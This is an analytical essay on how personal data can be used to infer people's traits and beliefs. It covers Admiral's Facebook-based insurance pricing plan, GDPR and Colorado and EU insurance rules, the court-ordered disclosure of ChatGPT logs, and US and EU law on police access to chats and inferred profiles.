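New drivers have no driving record, so insurers set their premiums by age, address and car. Admiral's app, firstcarquote, was aimed mainly at people aged 17 to 21 and would have asked permission to read their Facebook posts and likes. According to IT Pro's *Facebook bars Admiral from analysing users' posts to price car insurance*, the app would have covered the previous six months but not photos.

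The software looked for short, concrete sentences, lists, and plans to meet friends at a set time and place rather than just "tonight". Admiral took these as signs of an organised person, who would probably drive carefully. It took many exclamation marks, or words such as "always" and "never", as signs of overconfidence, according to The Next Web (2016).

Drivers who scored well would have received 5% to 15% off Admiral's usual price, and the company promised that nobody would pay more because of the test. BBC's *Facebook blocks Admiral's car insurance discount plan* gives £1,287 as the average price of the cheapest comprehensive policy for drivers aged 17 to 22. At that price, the discount would have been worth about £64 to £193.

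Admiral's plan relied on predicting personality from posts, then accidents from personality. The psychologist David Stillwell, who had turned down Cambridge Analytica, defended the first step in *There really is a link between your Facebook posts and your personality* (2016). He reported a correlation of 0.56 between traits predicted from likes and people's own answers to a personality test, compared with 0.58 for ratings by spouses and 0.27 for ratings by colleagues. But a correlation of 0.56 accounts for only about 31% of the variation in people's answers.

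The second step is harder to assess. Admiral said it had matched personality assessments to real claims and that the link with driving was "proven", but its website gave no further detail, according to Finextra's *Admiral forced to pull plans to use Facebook posts*.

### Facebook's terms stopped the plan

Facebook's rules for app developers prohibited using its data "to make decisions about eligibility", as quoted in Open Rights Group's *Facebook is right to stop Admiral insurance from using its data*. The rule gave the interest rate on a loan as an example, so it evidently covered prices, such as Admiral's discount, as well as who could get insurance. Facebook refused to supply the data even for users who had agreed. Admiral still launched the app, but used Facebook only for logging in and asked applicants questions instead.

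The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, merely commented that companies must use personal information fairly and tell people how they will use it.

Facebook said it was protecting its users' privacy, but The Register (2016) suggested it was really protecting its exclusive access to valuable data. The BBC's technology editor pointed out another commercial reason: people who knew insurers were reading their posts might write false ones, which would spoil Facebook's advertising profiles.

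A platform's terms are weak protection because the platform can change them and they don't bind an insurer that gets its data elsewhere. Facebook could block Admiral because the app needed a connection to Facebook's systems. It now takes a chatbot user a minute to copy out the memory stored about her, and an insurer could offer her 10% off for that text without connecting to the chatbot company's systems.

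### Would the plan be lawful now?

Article 9 of the GDPR does not mention conscientiousness, the trait closest to what Admiral was measuring. Sibley, Osborne and Duckitt (2012) pooled 73 studies and found a correlation of only about 0.1 between conscientiousness and political conservatism. That is far too weak to reveal how any one driver votes, so the score alone probably falls outside Article 9.

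Six months of posts and likes will often include a church page or a complaint about a political party. Under the EU Court of Justice's Facebook judgment, one such item can bring the whole collection under Article 9. In the EU, Admiral would therefore probably need explicit consent to use the posts and likes, even if it never looked for anyone's religion. A British insurer might not need it, because the ICO takes a narrower approach that gives weight to the purpose. Neither approach solves the problem of friends who appear in the posts but haven't consented.

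Consent must also be freely given. The Open Rights Group, a British campaign group, argued that young people short of money might feel pushed into the scheme. That is a fair worry, but a driver who refused could still have bought a policy at the normal price, whereas Grindr's users could only accept or leave. The consent would probably be valid as long as Admiral did not raise the normal price for drivers who refused.

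Admiral's position would be weaker on data minimisation, which applies even with consent. Insurers already offer young drivers discounts for fitting a "black box" that records how they drive. An insurer that can measure driving directly will find it harder to argue that it needs to read someone's posts. The black box also carries a privacy risk, since one that records locations will record trips to a mosque or a political party meeting.

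If software alone sets the price, the GDPR's Article 22 may apply too. Losing a £64 discount is probably not a "significant" effect, but being refused cover might well be, because driving without insurance is illegal. Under the *SCHUFA* judgment, an insurer could not avoid Article 22 by buying the score from another company if it relied heavily on that score. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the British version of Article 22 for decisions that use no special category data, so in Britain more now depends on whether the posts count as special category data.

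A careful version of the plan would probably be lawful in both the UK and the EU. Admiral would have to ask for explicit consent, offer a fair price to people who refuse, and show that the posts improve its predictions enough to justify reading them.

### Colorado's law on external data

Colorado's law focuses on outcomes for groups of customers instead of consent. *Senate Bill 21-169*, which became law in July 2021, regulates insurers' use of "external consumer data" and of models that draw on them. Such data supplement the traditional questions or serve as "lifestyle indicators". The act's examples include social media habits, purchasing habits and locations, so it would clearly cover Admiral's scheme.

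The act bans unfair discrimination by race, colour, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability, gender identity or gender expression. Using external data is unfair if:

- the data correlate with one of these traits;
- the result is disproportionately bad for people who have it;
- the bad result exceeds "the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", which includes the insurer's losses.

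The insurer need not have intended this. A Christian who often posts "God is always good!" shows two of Admiral's signs of overconfidence. If such posts cause members of her church to pay 12% more on average, the insurer has a defence if their claims also cost 12% more. If their claims cost only 4% more, it probably doesn't, although the act doesn't specify how close the match must be.

Religion is the only kind of belief on the list. Like Colorado's privacy act, this act omits political opinions, so it would not stop an insurer from charging more for a writing style common among Republicans.

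In practice, even religion has little protection so far. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) extended the state's detailed rules for life insurers, in place since 2023, to car and health insurers from October 2025. Insurers must list every external data source and model they use, take responsibility for their vendors, and give customers the information they need to act on an adverse decision. But the checks the regulation requires cover only discrimination "with respect to race".

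Colorado also has not adopted its 2023 draft rules on how insurers should test. In October 2025, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) excused life insurers from describing tests in their 2024 and 2025 reports, but not in later ones. A June 2026 version extended the waiver to car and health insurers and made it last until the state adopts testing rules, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*.

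Testing for religious discrimination would also create a privacy problem, because the insurer would need to know which customers are religious, and the act does not require it to ask them. One way to test for racial discrimination is to estimate customers' race from their names and addresses, but Debevoise's *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025) warns that this introduces a significant error rate. A similar method for religion would require insurers to infer every customer's religion. They could limit the privacy risk by using these estimates only for statistics and then deleting them.

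A customer who suspects discrimination can't use the insurer's filings in a lawsuit, because the act makes them confidential and inadmissible in private cases. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, which also covers insurance, may help her more if an outside company sold the score.

Many other states have adopted a looser model bulletin that the American insurance commissioners issued in 2023. The Casualty Actuarial Society calls Colorado's requirements notably more specific.

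### EU rules for life, health and car insurance

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess risk or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance as high-risk. When the postponed rules take effect in December 2027, insurers will have to assess such a system's impact on fundamental rights before using it, and customers will be able to ask what part the system played in a decision that significantly affects them. The list does not include car insurance, so these duties would not apply to a scheme like Admiral's unless the same software were used to price life or health policies.

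The *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025), from the EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, explains how existing insurance law applies to insurers' use of AI and creates no new duties. EIOPA expects insurers to treat customers fairly, make reasonable efforts to remove biases from their data, and explain on request, in plain language, how AI influenced a decision with a material impact on the customer. An insurer remains responsible for systems it buys from others.

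Under the opinion, insurers should also remove proxies for forbidden characteristics unless the proxies serve a legitimate aim and are appropriate and necessary. EIOPA takes its examples from the Commission's guidelines on sex discrimination. A car insurer may charge more for a powerful engine, although men drive more powerful cars on average. But it may not base the price on the driver's height or weight, because that would only be a way of charging men more.

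Admiral's signals could be risk factors in their own right, like a car's engine, or proxies for a trait such as sex, like a driver's height. Writing lists is a risk factor if people who do it drive more carefully, whatever their religion or sex, but only a proxy if it predicts fewer claims just because one group writes more lists. To tell which, an insurer has to compare drivers within each group, because a correlation between lists and claims across all customers could arise either way.

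In July 2026 EIOPA and the EU's banking and markets supervisors jointly called for a common approach to AI risks in finance, according to Gazeta Ubezpieczeniowa's *Europejscy nadzorcy chcą wspólnego podejścia do ryzyk AI w sektorze finansowym* (2026). The industry association Insurance Europe had argued in response to a draft of EIOPA's opinion that further obligations would hamper innovation without better protecting consumers.

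### Does better prediction make prices fairer?

Insurers usually call a price fair if customers with the same risk pay the same. By that standard, the existing system is unfair to careful teenagers. As Stillwell argued, most teenagers take driving seriously, but they can't distinguish themselves from the minority whose crashes raise everyone's premiums.

Suppose an insurer covers 500 careful drivers, who cost it £900 each in claims, and 500 riskier ones, who cost it £1,500 each. If it can't tell them apart, it has to charge them all £1,200, ignoring its own costs and profit. It then buys a personality score that gives a good mark to 70% of the careful drivers and, wrongly, to 30% of the riskier ones.

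| | Careful drivers | Riskier drivers | Average cost of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good mark | 350 | 150 | £1,080 |
| No good mark | 150 | 350 | £1,320 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | £1,200 |

If the insurer charges each group what it costs to insure, drivers with a good mark get a 10% discount, which is within the range Admiral offered. Careful drivers pay £48 less on average, which supports the insurers' argument. But 150 careful drivers pay £120 more because of how they write, and 150 riskier drivers pay £120 less.

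The example also casts doubt on the promise that nobody will pay more. An insurer can absorb the discounts during a trial, but once the drivers with good marks pay only £1,080, the £1,200 that each of the others pays no longer covers their costs. A driver who keeps her posts private ends up in the expensive group, whatever her driving is like. Her consent is then much less free than when refusing only meant paying the usual price.

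Jim Killock, then head of the Open Rights Group, raised two further objections: such scores could repeat biases about race, gender, religion or sexuality, and people might censor themselves online for fear of a bad score. The first is a reason to test for proxies, especially where no rule requires it. The second applies to some extent to every insurance discount, since a black box that records driving also changes behaviour. But braking gently to earn a discount makes a driver safer, while giving up exclamation marks does not.

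Stillwell thought people would find it hard to cheat, because software would detect it if someone who had posted about parties for years suddenly liked chess the day before applying. This makes the score more reliable but strengthens the second objection, because a teenager who wanted the discount would have to watch what she posted for months.

### Whether insurers use such profiles today

There seems to be no solid public evidence that insurers now use value profiles or people's chatbot conversations to set prices. In 2016 Louise Haigh, a Labour politician, told the BBC that other insurers were "undoubtedly" using social media to set premiums, but the BBC's report gives no example. Which?'s *Could your Facebook posts affect your car insurance quotes?* (2018) suggested that insurers could still do this to some extent, but that does not show that they did.

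EIOPA's *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) found that nearly two-thirds of 347 insurers in 25 countries used generative AI, though most were still at the proof-of-concept stage. About 64% of the uses were internal, such as analysing documents and helping programmers, according to DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026). A newsletter by Lehtmets lists customer service chatbots, targeted advertising and the analysis of callers' moods among the most common uses of AI in selling insurance. The last two infer something about a customer, but neither uses her values to price her policy.

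The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because insurers guard their pricing models closely and Colorado keeps their filings secret. Customers in the UK or the EU can still use their right of access to check their own cases.

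## Courts and police: the order to hand over ChatGPT conversations

On 5 January 2026 a federal judge in New York confirmed that OpenAI must hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations to newspapers suing it for copyright infringement. The users had no part in the lawsuit, and the newspapers had no interest in anyone's religion or politics. But anyone who obtains a conversation can use a language model to infer the user's beliefs, so the rules on who can demand conversations also affect who can compile value profiles. Most of these rules are American because the largest chatbot companies are based in the United States.

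### From preserving conversations to producing them

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and other publishers brought similar cases. They allege, among other things, that ChatGPT reproduces passages from their articles. To prove this, they needed to see what ChatGPT had written for its users.

On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output due for deletion, including conversations that users had deleted themselves. Three days later she refused to reconsider, as the Southern District of New York's *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025) records. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. OpenAI therefore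 also had to keep deleted conversations about personal beliefs, such as a user's loss of faith, even if that user had not infringed copyright.

A user named Hunt objected that the order created a "nationwide mass surveillance program". Judge Wang rejected this because "the judiciary is not a law enforcement agency". *Judge denies creating "mass surveillance program" harming all ChatGPT users* quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, warning that police and private litigants would soon seek chat histories as they already seek search histories.

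OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations ended in September 2025. By then the parties were arguing about which older ones it had to hand over. According to OpenAI (2025), the publishers first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion, then asked for 120 million and settled for 20 million. OpenAI thought it had agreed only to search the sample for relevant conversations. On 7 November 2025 Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million after removing identifying details. In December she extended the order to a group of authors who were also suing, and in January Stein affirmed her decisions.

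In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers another 88 million logs of output from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to penalise OpenAI, alleging that it had misrepresented its ability to search its training data. The case was still active in October, when the court issued another order, listed in OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*.

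### The court's reasons and OpenAI's objections

Wang held that the whole sample was relevant because conversations that reproduce articles support the publishers' claims, and the others bear on OpenAI's defence by showing what else people do with ChatGPT. On this reasoning, a conversation about prayer is relevant because it shows a use of ChatGPT unrelated to newspapers.

OpenAI proposed a narrower method, in which the parties would search the conversations for passages that matched the publishers' articles and use software to classify the rest without disclosing their text. The publishers and their expert had estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of ChatGPT conversations were specifically relevant, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. Stein rejected the proposal, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Data Privacy and Security Insider's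 *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that he held that a court does not have to choose the least burdensome way of producing evidence. The publishers had some reason to want all the conversations, because a search for matching text can miss close paraphrases.

The second dispute was about privacy. In the November order, the Southern District of New York relied on OpenAI's "exhaustive de-identification" and on a protective order that limits how the parties may use the evidence. OpenAI replied that its process removes names, contact details and identifying numbers but leaves private information that does not identify anyone, such as a user's immigration status. It also pointed out that Wang had refused to make the Times hand over its employees' chats with OpenAI's models. Unlike the Times, ChatGPT's users had no opportunity to defend their privacy in court.

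Stein nevertheless found that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs, as quoted in MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). The conditions of access limit the harm, since the publishers can search the logs but may not copy or print anything that is not directly relevant, according to OpenAI's account in Ars Technica's *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*. A lawyer who tried to compile a list of religious users would risk punishment by the court, but these conditions would not bind someone who stole the files.

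### Does removing names protect a person's beliefs?

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, tested how much a language model can infer from conversations after a filter has removed what people say about themselves. They paid people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories and answer questions about themselves. The language model Llama 3.3 first removed messages in which users stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. It then guessed the country, gender and age group of 1,057 users from their remaining messages.

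The researchers report weighted F1 scores, which are averages of each group's F1 score, weighted by group size. The baseline in the table is the score from always giving the most common answer.

| Attribute | Model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Age group | 0.51 | 0.23 |

The model needed only the first 5% of messages for at least half of the users whose country or gender it got right, so the filter did not strongly anonymise the histories. But the model's errors followed stereotypes. It treated technical questions as a sign that the user was a man and fluent English as a sign that the user was American. It recognised only half of the women and about half of the Pakistanis, and placed none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age group.

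The evidence about beliefs is much weaker. The model also guessed the religion of 212 of the Indian users, scoring 0.71, and their vote in the 2024 election, scoring 0.52. About 80% of Indians are Hindu. In a group with that share, a program that always answered "Hindu" would also score 0.71, so the result may not show any ability to infer religion from chats. Guesses based on the same people's YouTube searches scored higher, at 0.83. The voting question had three possible answers, and random guessing would score about 0.33 if they were equally common. The chats therefore probably revealed something about people's politics, but not enough to rely on for any one person.

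OpenAI's process removes less from the court's logs than was removed from the donated histories. A statement such as "I am a Quaker" can stay in the text because it does not identify anyone, and the user's religion then does not have to be inferred. However, the donors had each written roughly 1,000 messages, while the court's sample consists of separate conversations chosen from billions, so most users probably appear in it only once or a few times.

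A belief recorded without a name can harm the person who holds it only if someone works out whose it is. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, a commentary on the November order, argues that cross-referencing 20 million records makes this far easier. It cites a Washington Post analysis of chats that found details as specific as the names of users' children. OpenAI had not de-identified those chats, so they show what people type rather than what remains after names are removed. De-identification is probably adequate for logs that lawyers search under a judge's supervision, but it would not justify publishing them.

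### Subpoena, court order or warrant

The publishers could demand the logs because they were suing the company that held them. American police who want one user's data from a company that is not a suspect usually rely on the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which distinguishes three kinds of demand.

| Demand | Who approves it | What the authorities must show | What they can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
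| Subpoena | Usually no judge | That the data are relevant to an investigation | Name, address, payment details, login times and IP addresses |
| Court order | A judge | Specific facts suggesting that the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation | Other records about the user, but not content |
| Warrant | A judge | Probable cause to expect evidence of a crime | The content of communications |

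The text of the act lets police obtain some stored content without a warrant, but a federal appeals court held in 2010 that the Constitution requires one for email, and large companies now generally insist on one. The act prevents private litigants from using a subpoena to get content from the provider. A husband in a divorce case, for example, can't make an email company produce his wife's messages, though he can ask the judge to order her to produce them.

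It is uncertain how far the act protects chatbot conversations, because Congress wrote it for email and rented computer storage. If a company may access a customer's stored content for anything other than storage or processing, the act does not protect that content. This arguably excludes conversations that a chatbot company may use for training or advertising. OpenAI's own policy is to require a warrant for content, but the company can change that policy without legislation.

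OpenAI reported that it received 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024 and disclosed data from 132 accounts in response. That is very few for a service with hundreds of millions of users, but the figures are two years old. In October 2025 Forbes reported the first known American warrant asking OpenAI to identify a ChatGPT user from his prompts, which he had described to an undercover agent. According to Inner City Press (2026), defence lawyers in New York asked a judge in June 2026 to quash a government subpoena to OpenAI, arguing that it was too broad and would reveal privileged material.

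### Chatrie and the data people leave with companies

The Fourth Amendment to the US constitution forbids unreasonable searches, which usually means that police need a warrant. For decades it did little to protect data held by companies. In *United States v. Miller* (1976) the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his cheques and deposit slips, because he had voluntarily given the information to the bank. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) it applied the same rule to the telephone numbers a person dials. If courts applied this third-party rule literally to chatbots, the constitution would not protect anything a user types.

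The US Supreme Court limited the rule in 2018 for phone companies' records of their customers' movements, and again in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). The second case began in 2019, when a man robbed a Virginia credit union of $195,000. The police obtained a warrant requiring Google to provide data about every phone within 150 metres of the building around that time. Google first supplied locations without names. The police narrowed the list in two steps, and Google then identified three users, including Okello Chatrie.

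On 29 June 2026 the court held, by six votes to three, that obtaining the data was a search. The government argued that Chatrie had chosen to switch on Google's Location History. Justice Elena Kagan replied that almost everything on a phone requires a similar choice, and that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". She compared the records to a personal journal that users consult and can edit, like emails or calendars stored on Google's servers.

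A chatbot's memory fits this description well, since the user can usually read it, correct it and rely on it. Chatrie's case concerned location, so the lower courts still have to decide whether the reasoning extends to chats. If it does, it undermines one of Stein's reasons for giving the publishers the logs, that users had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI. His order could still stand, because the Fourth Amendment restricts the government, not a newspaper's requests for evidence in a civil case. But users could then expect privacy from the police and hardly any from strangers in a copyright dispute, which would be odd.

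The justices in the majority disagreed about the reasons. Only five, including Kagan, joined her opinion, according to WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026). Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but preferred to treat such data as the user's property, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026). That theory fits a user's own messages better than a note the company's software wrote about the user. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought Chatrie had no expectation of privacy in the data, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports.

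The Supreme Court left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid. The answer could matter for inferred profiles, because police could search for beliefs in a similar way. After an attack on a clinic, for instance, they might ask a chatbot company for every user in the city whose chatbot memory indicates strong opposition to abortion. Nearly everyone on that list would be innocent, and many would be there because of a wrong inference about their views. A judge who required probable cause for each person would have to refuse the request.

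Storing data on users' own devices is a more reliable safeguard than a court ruling. Google has stored Location History this way since July 2025, and it told the court that it can no longer answer warrants for that data. A chatbot company could do the same with memory, but it would still have any conversations it kept on its servers.

### Is an inferred profile content or a company's own record?

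The police might want only an AI's note about a user, such as "probably religious, distrusts the government", and not the conversations behind it. Under the Stored Communications Act, they need a warrant if the note is content, but only a court order if it is a record about the customer. No American court seems to have decided which it is.

The act defines content as information concerning the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication. A note summarising what someone's messages reveal about her faith easily fits this definition. The argument against treating the note as content is that she never communicated it to anyone. In a 2014 case about Facebook and the game company Zynga, a federal appeals court defined content as the message a person intends to convey, rather than information generated about the message. A user who asks for a recipe during Ramadan intends to convey a question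 about food, and the company infers the label "Muslim" from it.

The first reading makes more sense. If police need a warrant to read a thousand messages, they should not be able to get a summary of the most sensitive content in those messages on weaker grounds. The argument is less persuasive for a score that a company infers from login times, because that score does not reveal what any message means. The Constitution might still protect such a score. In *Chatrie* the court stressed that location data can reveal religious and political associations, and the score may reveal them more directly. But the comparison with a journal does not fit a score that the user can neither see nor edit.

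Police may also avoid the question by buying a profile. The act restricts companies that provide communication or storage services, not data brokers that got their information elsewhere. Venntel, the Gravy Analytics subsidiary in the FTC's case, sold phone location data to federal agencies.

### Heppner and the proposal for an AI privilege

American law generally protects what people tell their lawyer, therapist or priest in confidence from both police and litigants. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) considered whether attorney-client privilege covers chats with AI. Bradley Heppner, a company executive, faced charges of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning that he was a target of the investigation, he used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to write reports on his possible defence. FBI agents with a warrant found 31 such documents at his home.

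Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that the government could read them, for three reasons:

- Claude is not a lawyer, so these were not communications between a client and his lawyer.
- They were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to use conversations for training and disclose them to third parties, including authorities.
- Heppner had not used Claude to get legal advice at his lawyers' direction, and Claude disclaims giving such advice.

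A related rule protects material prepared for a lawsuit. Rakoff held that it did not apply either, because Heppner's lawyers had not asked for the reports and the reports did not reflect their strategy at the time.

The first reason is hard to dispute, but the second is weaker because clients and lawyers routinely exchange confidential emails through companies that also reserve the right to answer legal demands. *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner* (Curl and Kshirsagar, 2026) calls the ruling flawed and asks whether a defendant who needs an AI translator to talk to his lawyer would lose the privilege too. A federal court in Michigan took a different view in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, where a woman representing herself had used AI to prepare her case. According to Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco*, the court treated AI programs as "tools, not persons", so using one did not disclose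 her material to an opponent. The two cases are partly compatible, because someone without a lawyer can't wait for a lawyer's instructions. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends Rakoff's result, arguing that a chatbot, unlike a word processor, responds to the user.

In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a broader solution, an "AI privilege" that would treat talking to an AI like talking to a doctor or lawyer. The best argument for it is the privilege for therapists, which the Supreme Court recognised in 1996 because people will not speak frankly if their words may be used against them. Many people now talk to a chatbot about doubts over their faith or marriage that they would once have taken to a priest or therapist.

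Ira Robbins argues in *Against an AI Privilege*, which Rakoff quotes, that every recognised privilege depends on "a trusting human relationship". A lawyer can lose her licence for breaching her duties to a client, and a chatbot has no licence that could be taken away. This shows that AI companies have not earned the privilege, but Congress could impose similar duties on them in return for it. The loss of evidence is a more serious objection. In October 2025 federal prosecutors cited a man's ChatGPT prompts when they charged him with starting the deadly Palisades fire in Los Angeles. A privilege for everything people type to a chatbot would protect plans for crimes as well as confessions of doubt, unless it had exceptions like those to the privileges for lawyers and therapists.

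OpenAI also has an interest in a privilege, which would have given it a reason to refuse the publishers' request. A privilege for conversations might not protect the memory a chatbot compiles from them, because the user did not write it. A narrower law would do more for people with inferred profiles. It could require a warrant for both chats and profiles, and make civil litigants search for relevant conversations before they receive other people's chats. OpenAI's rejected proposal shows such a search is at least conceivable. The law could also give people who use a chatbot in place of a lawyer the protection that the Michigan court gave.

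### Foreign orders and electronic evidence in the EU

Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a court judgment or official decision from outside the EU that requires a company to disclose personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty. An American judge's order in a copyright case does not meet that condition by itself.

Article 48 is a limited barrier because it leaves open the GDPR's other grounds for sending data abroad, including an exception for transfers necessary for legal claims. Article 9 has a similar exception for special category data. A company would have to show that the transfer was necessary. That would be difficult for 20 million conversations if only a few hundred contained what the publishers were looking for. American judges are also not bound by Article 48. The Supreme Court held in 1987 that they may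 order a party to produce evidence even if foreign law forbids it, after weighing the other country's interests. A company with European users may therefore be unable to comply with both an American court order and the GDPR.

The EU's e-Evidence Regulation has applied since 18 August 2026. It lets authorities in one member state order a service provider in another to produce data for a criminal case, normally within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. A prosecutor can demand a user's name and contact details for any offence. A demand for content requires a judge's approval and, in most cases, an offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years in prison.

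The regulation largely settles whether an inferred profile counts as content, a question that American law leaves open. It defines content as any digital data other than subscriber data and traffic data, such as the time or route of a message. An inferred profile is neither, so it counts as content. But the regulation may not cover every chatbot. It covers a service that processes data for its users only if storage is a "defining component" of the service, which is easier to argue for a chatbot with a long memory than for one that forgets each conversation.

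### Guessing the politics of visa holders

Governments can sometimes learn people's political views without a company's help, because many people express them in public. In March 2025 Axios reported that the US State Department was using AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students. The programme, called "Catch and Revoke", aimed to cancel the visas of people who appeared to support Hamas, a Palestinian group that the United States classifies as a terrorist organisation. Officials have not disclosed which software they used or how often it was wrong.

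The government argues that a visa is a privilege and that immigration law has long allowed it to exclude foreigners who endorse terrorism. It also sees no reason to ignore public posts. Neither the Stored Communications Act nor *Chatrie* prevents this, because police don't need a warrant to read a public post.

Three trade unions, represented by the EFF and others, sued in October 2025. They argue that the government is violating the First Amendment by searching for opinions it dislikes, including lawful criticism of Israel and of American policy. They say that members have deleted posts and stopped discussing politics online because they fear the software. In September 2025, in a separate case brought by university teachers, William Young, a federal judge in Boston, ruled that the administration had unlawfully targeted noncitizens for deportation over pro-Palestinian speech. The government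 had denied having such a policy.

The government has a strong case when a person has plainly praised an attack. But false labels would be an even bigger problem here than in the earlier example of 1,000 people if the view is rarer. If 100 of 100,000 students had endorsed Hamas, a program that found 90 of them and wrongly flagged only 1% of the others would list 1,089 people, 999 of them wrongly. An official can check each name, but the posts that the program mislabeled, such as a slogan or a photograph from a march, may mislead the official too. Students who can't tell which slogans will put them on the list have good reason to post nothing political.
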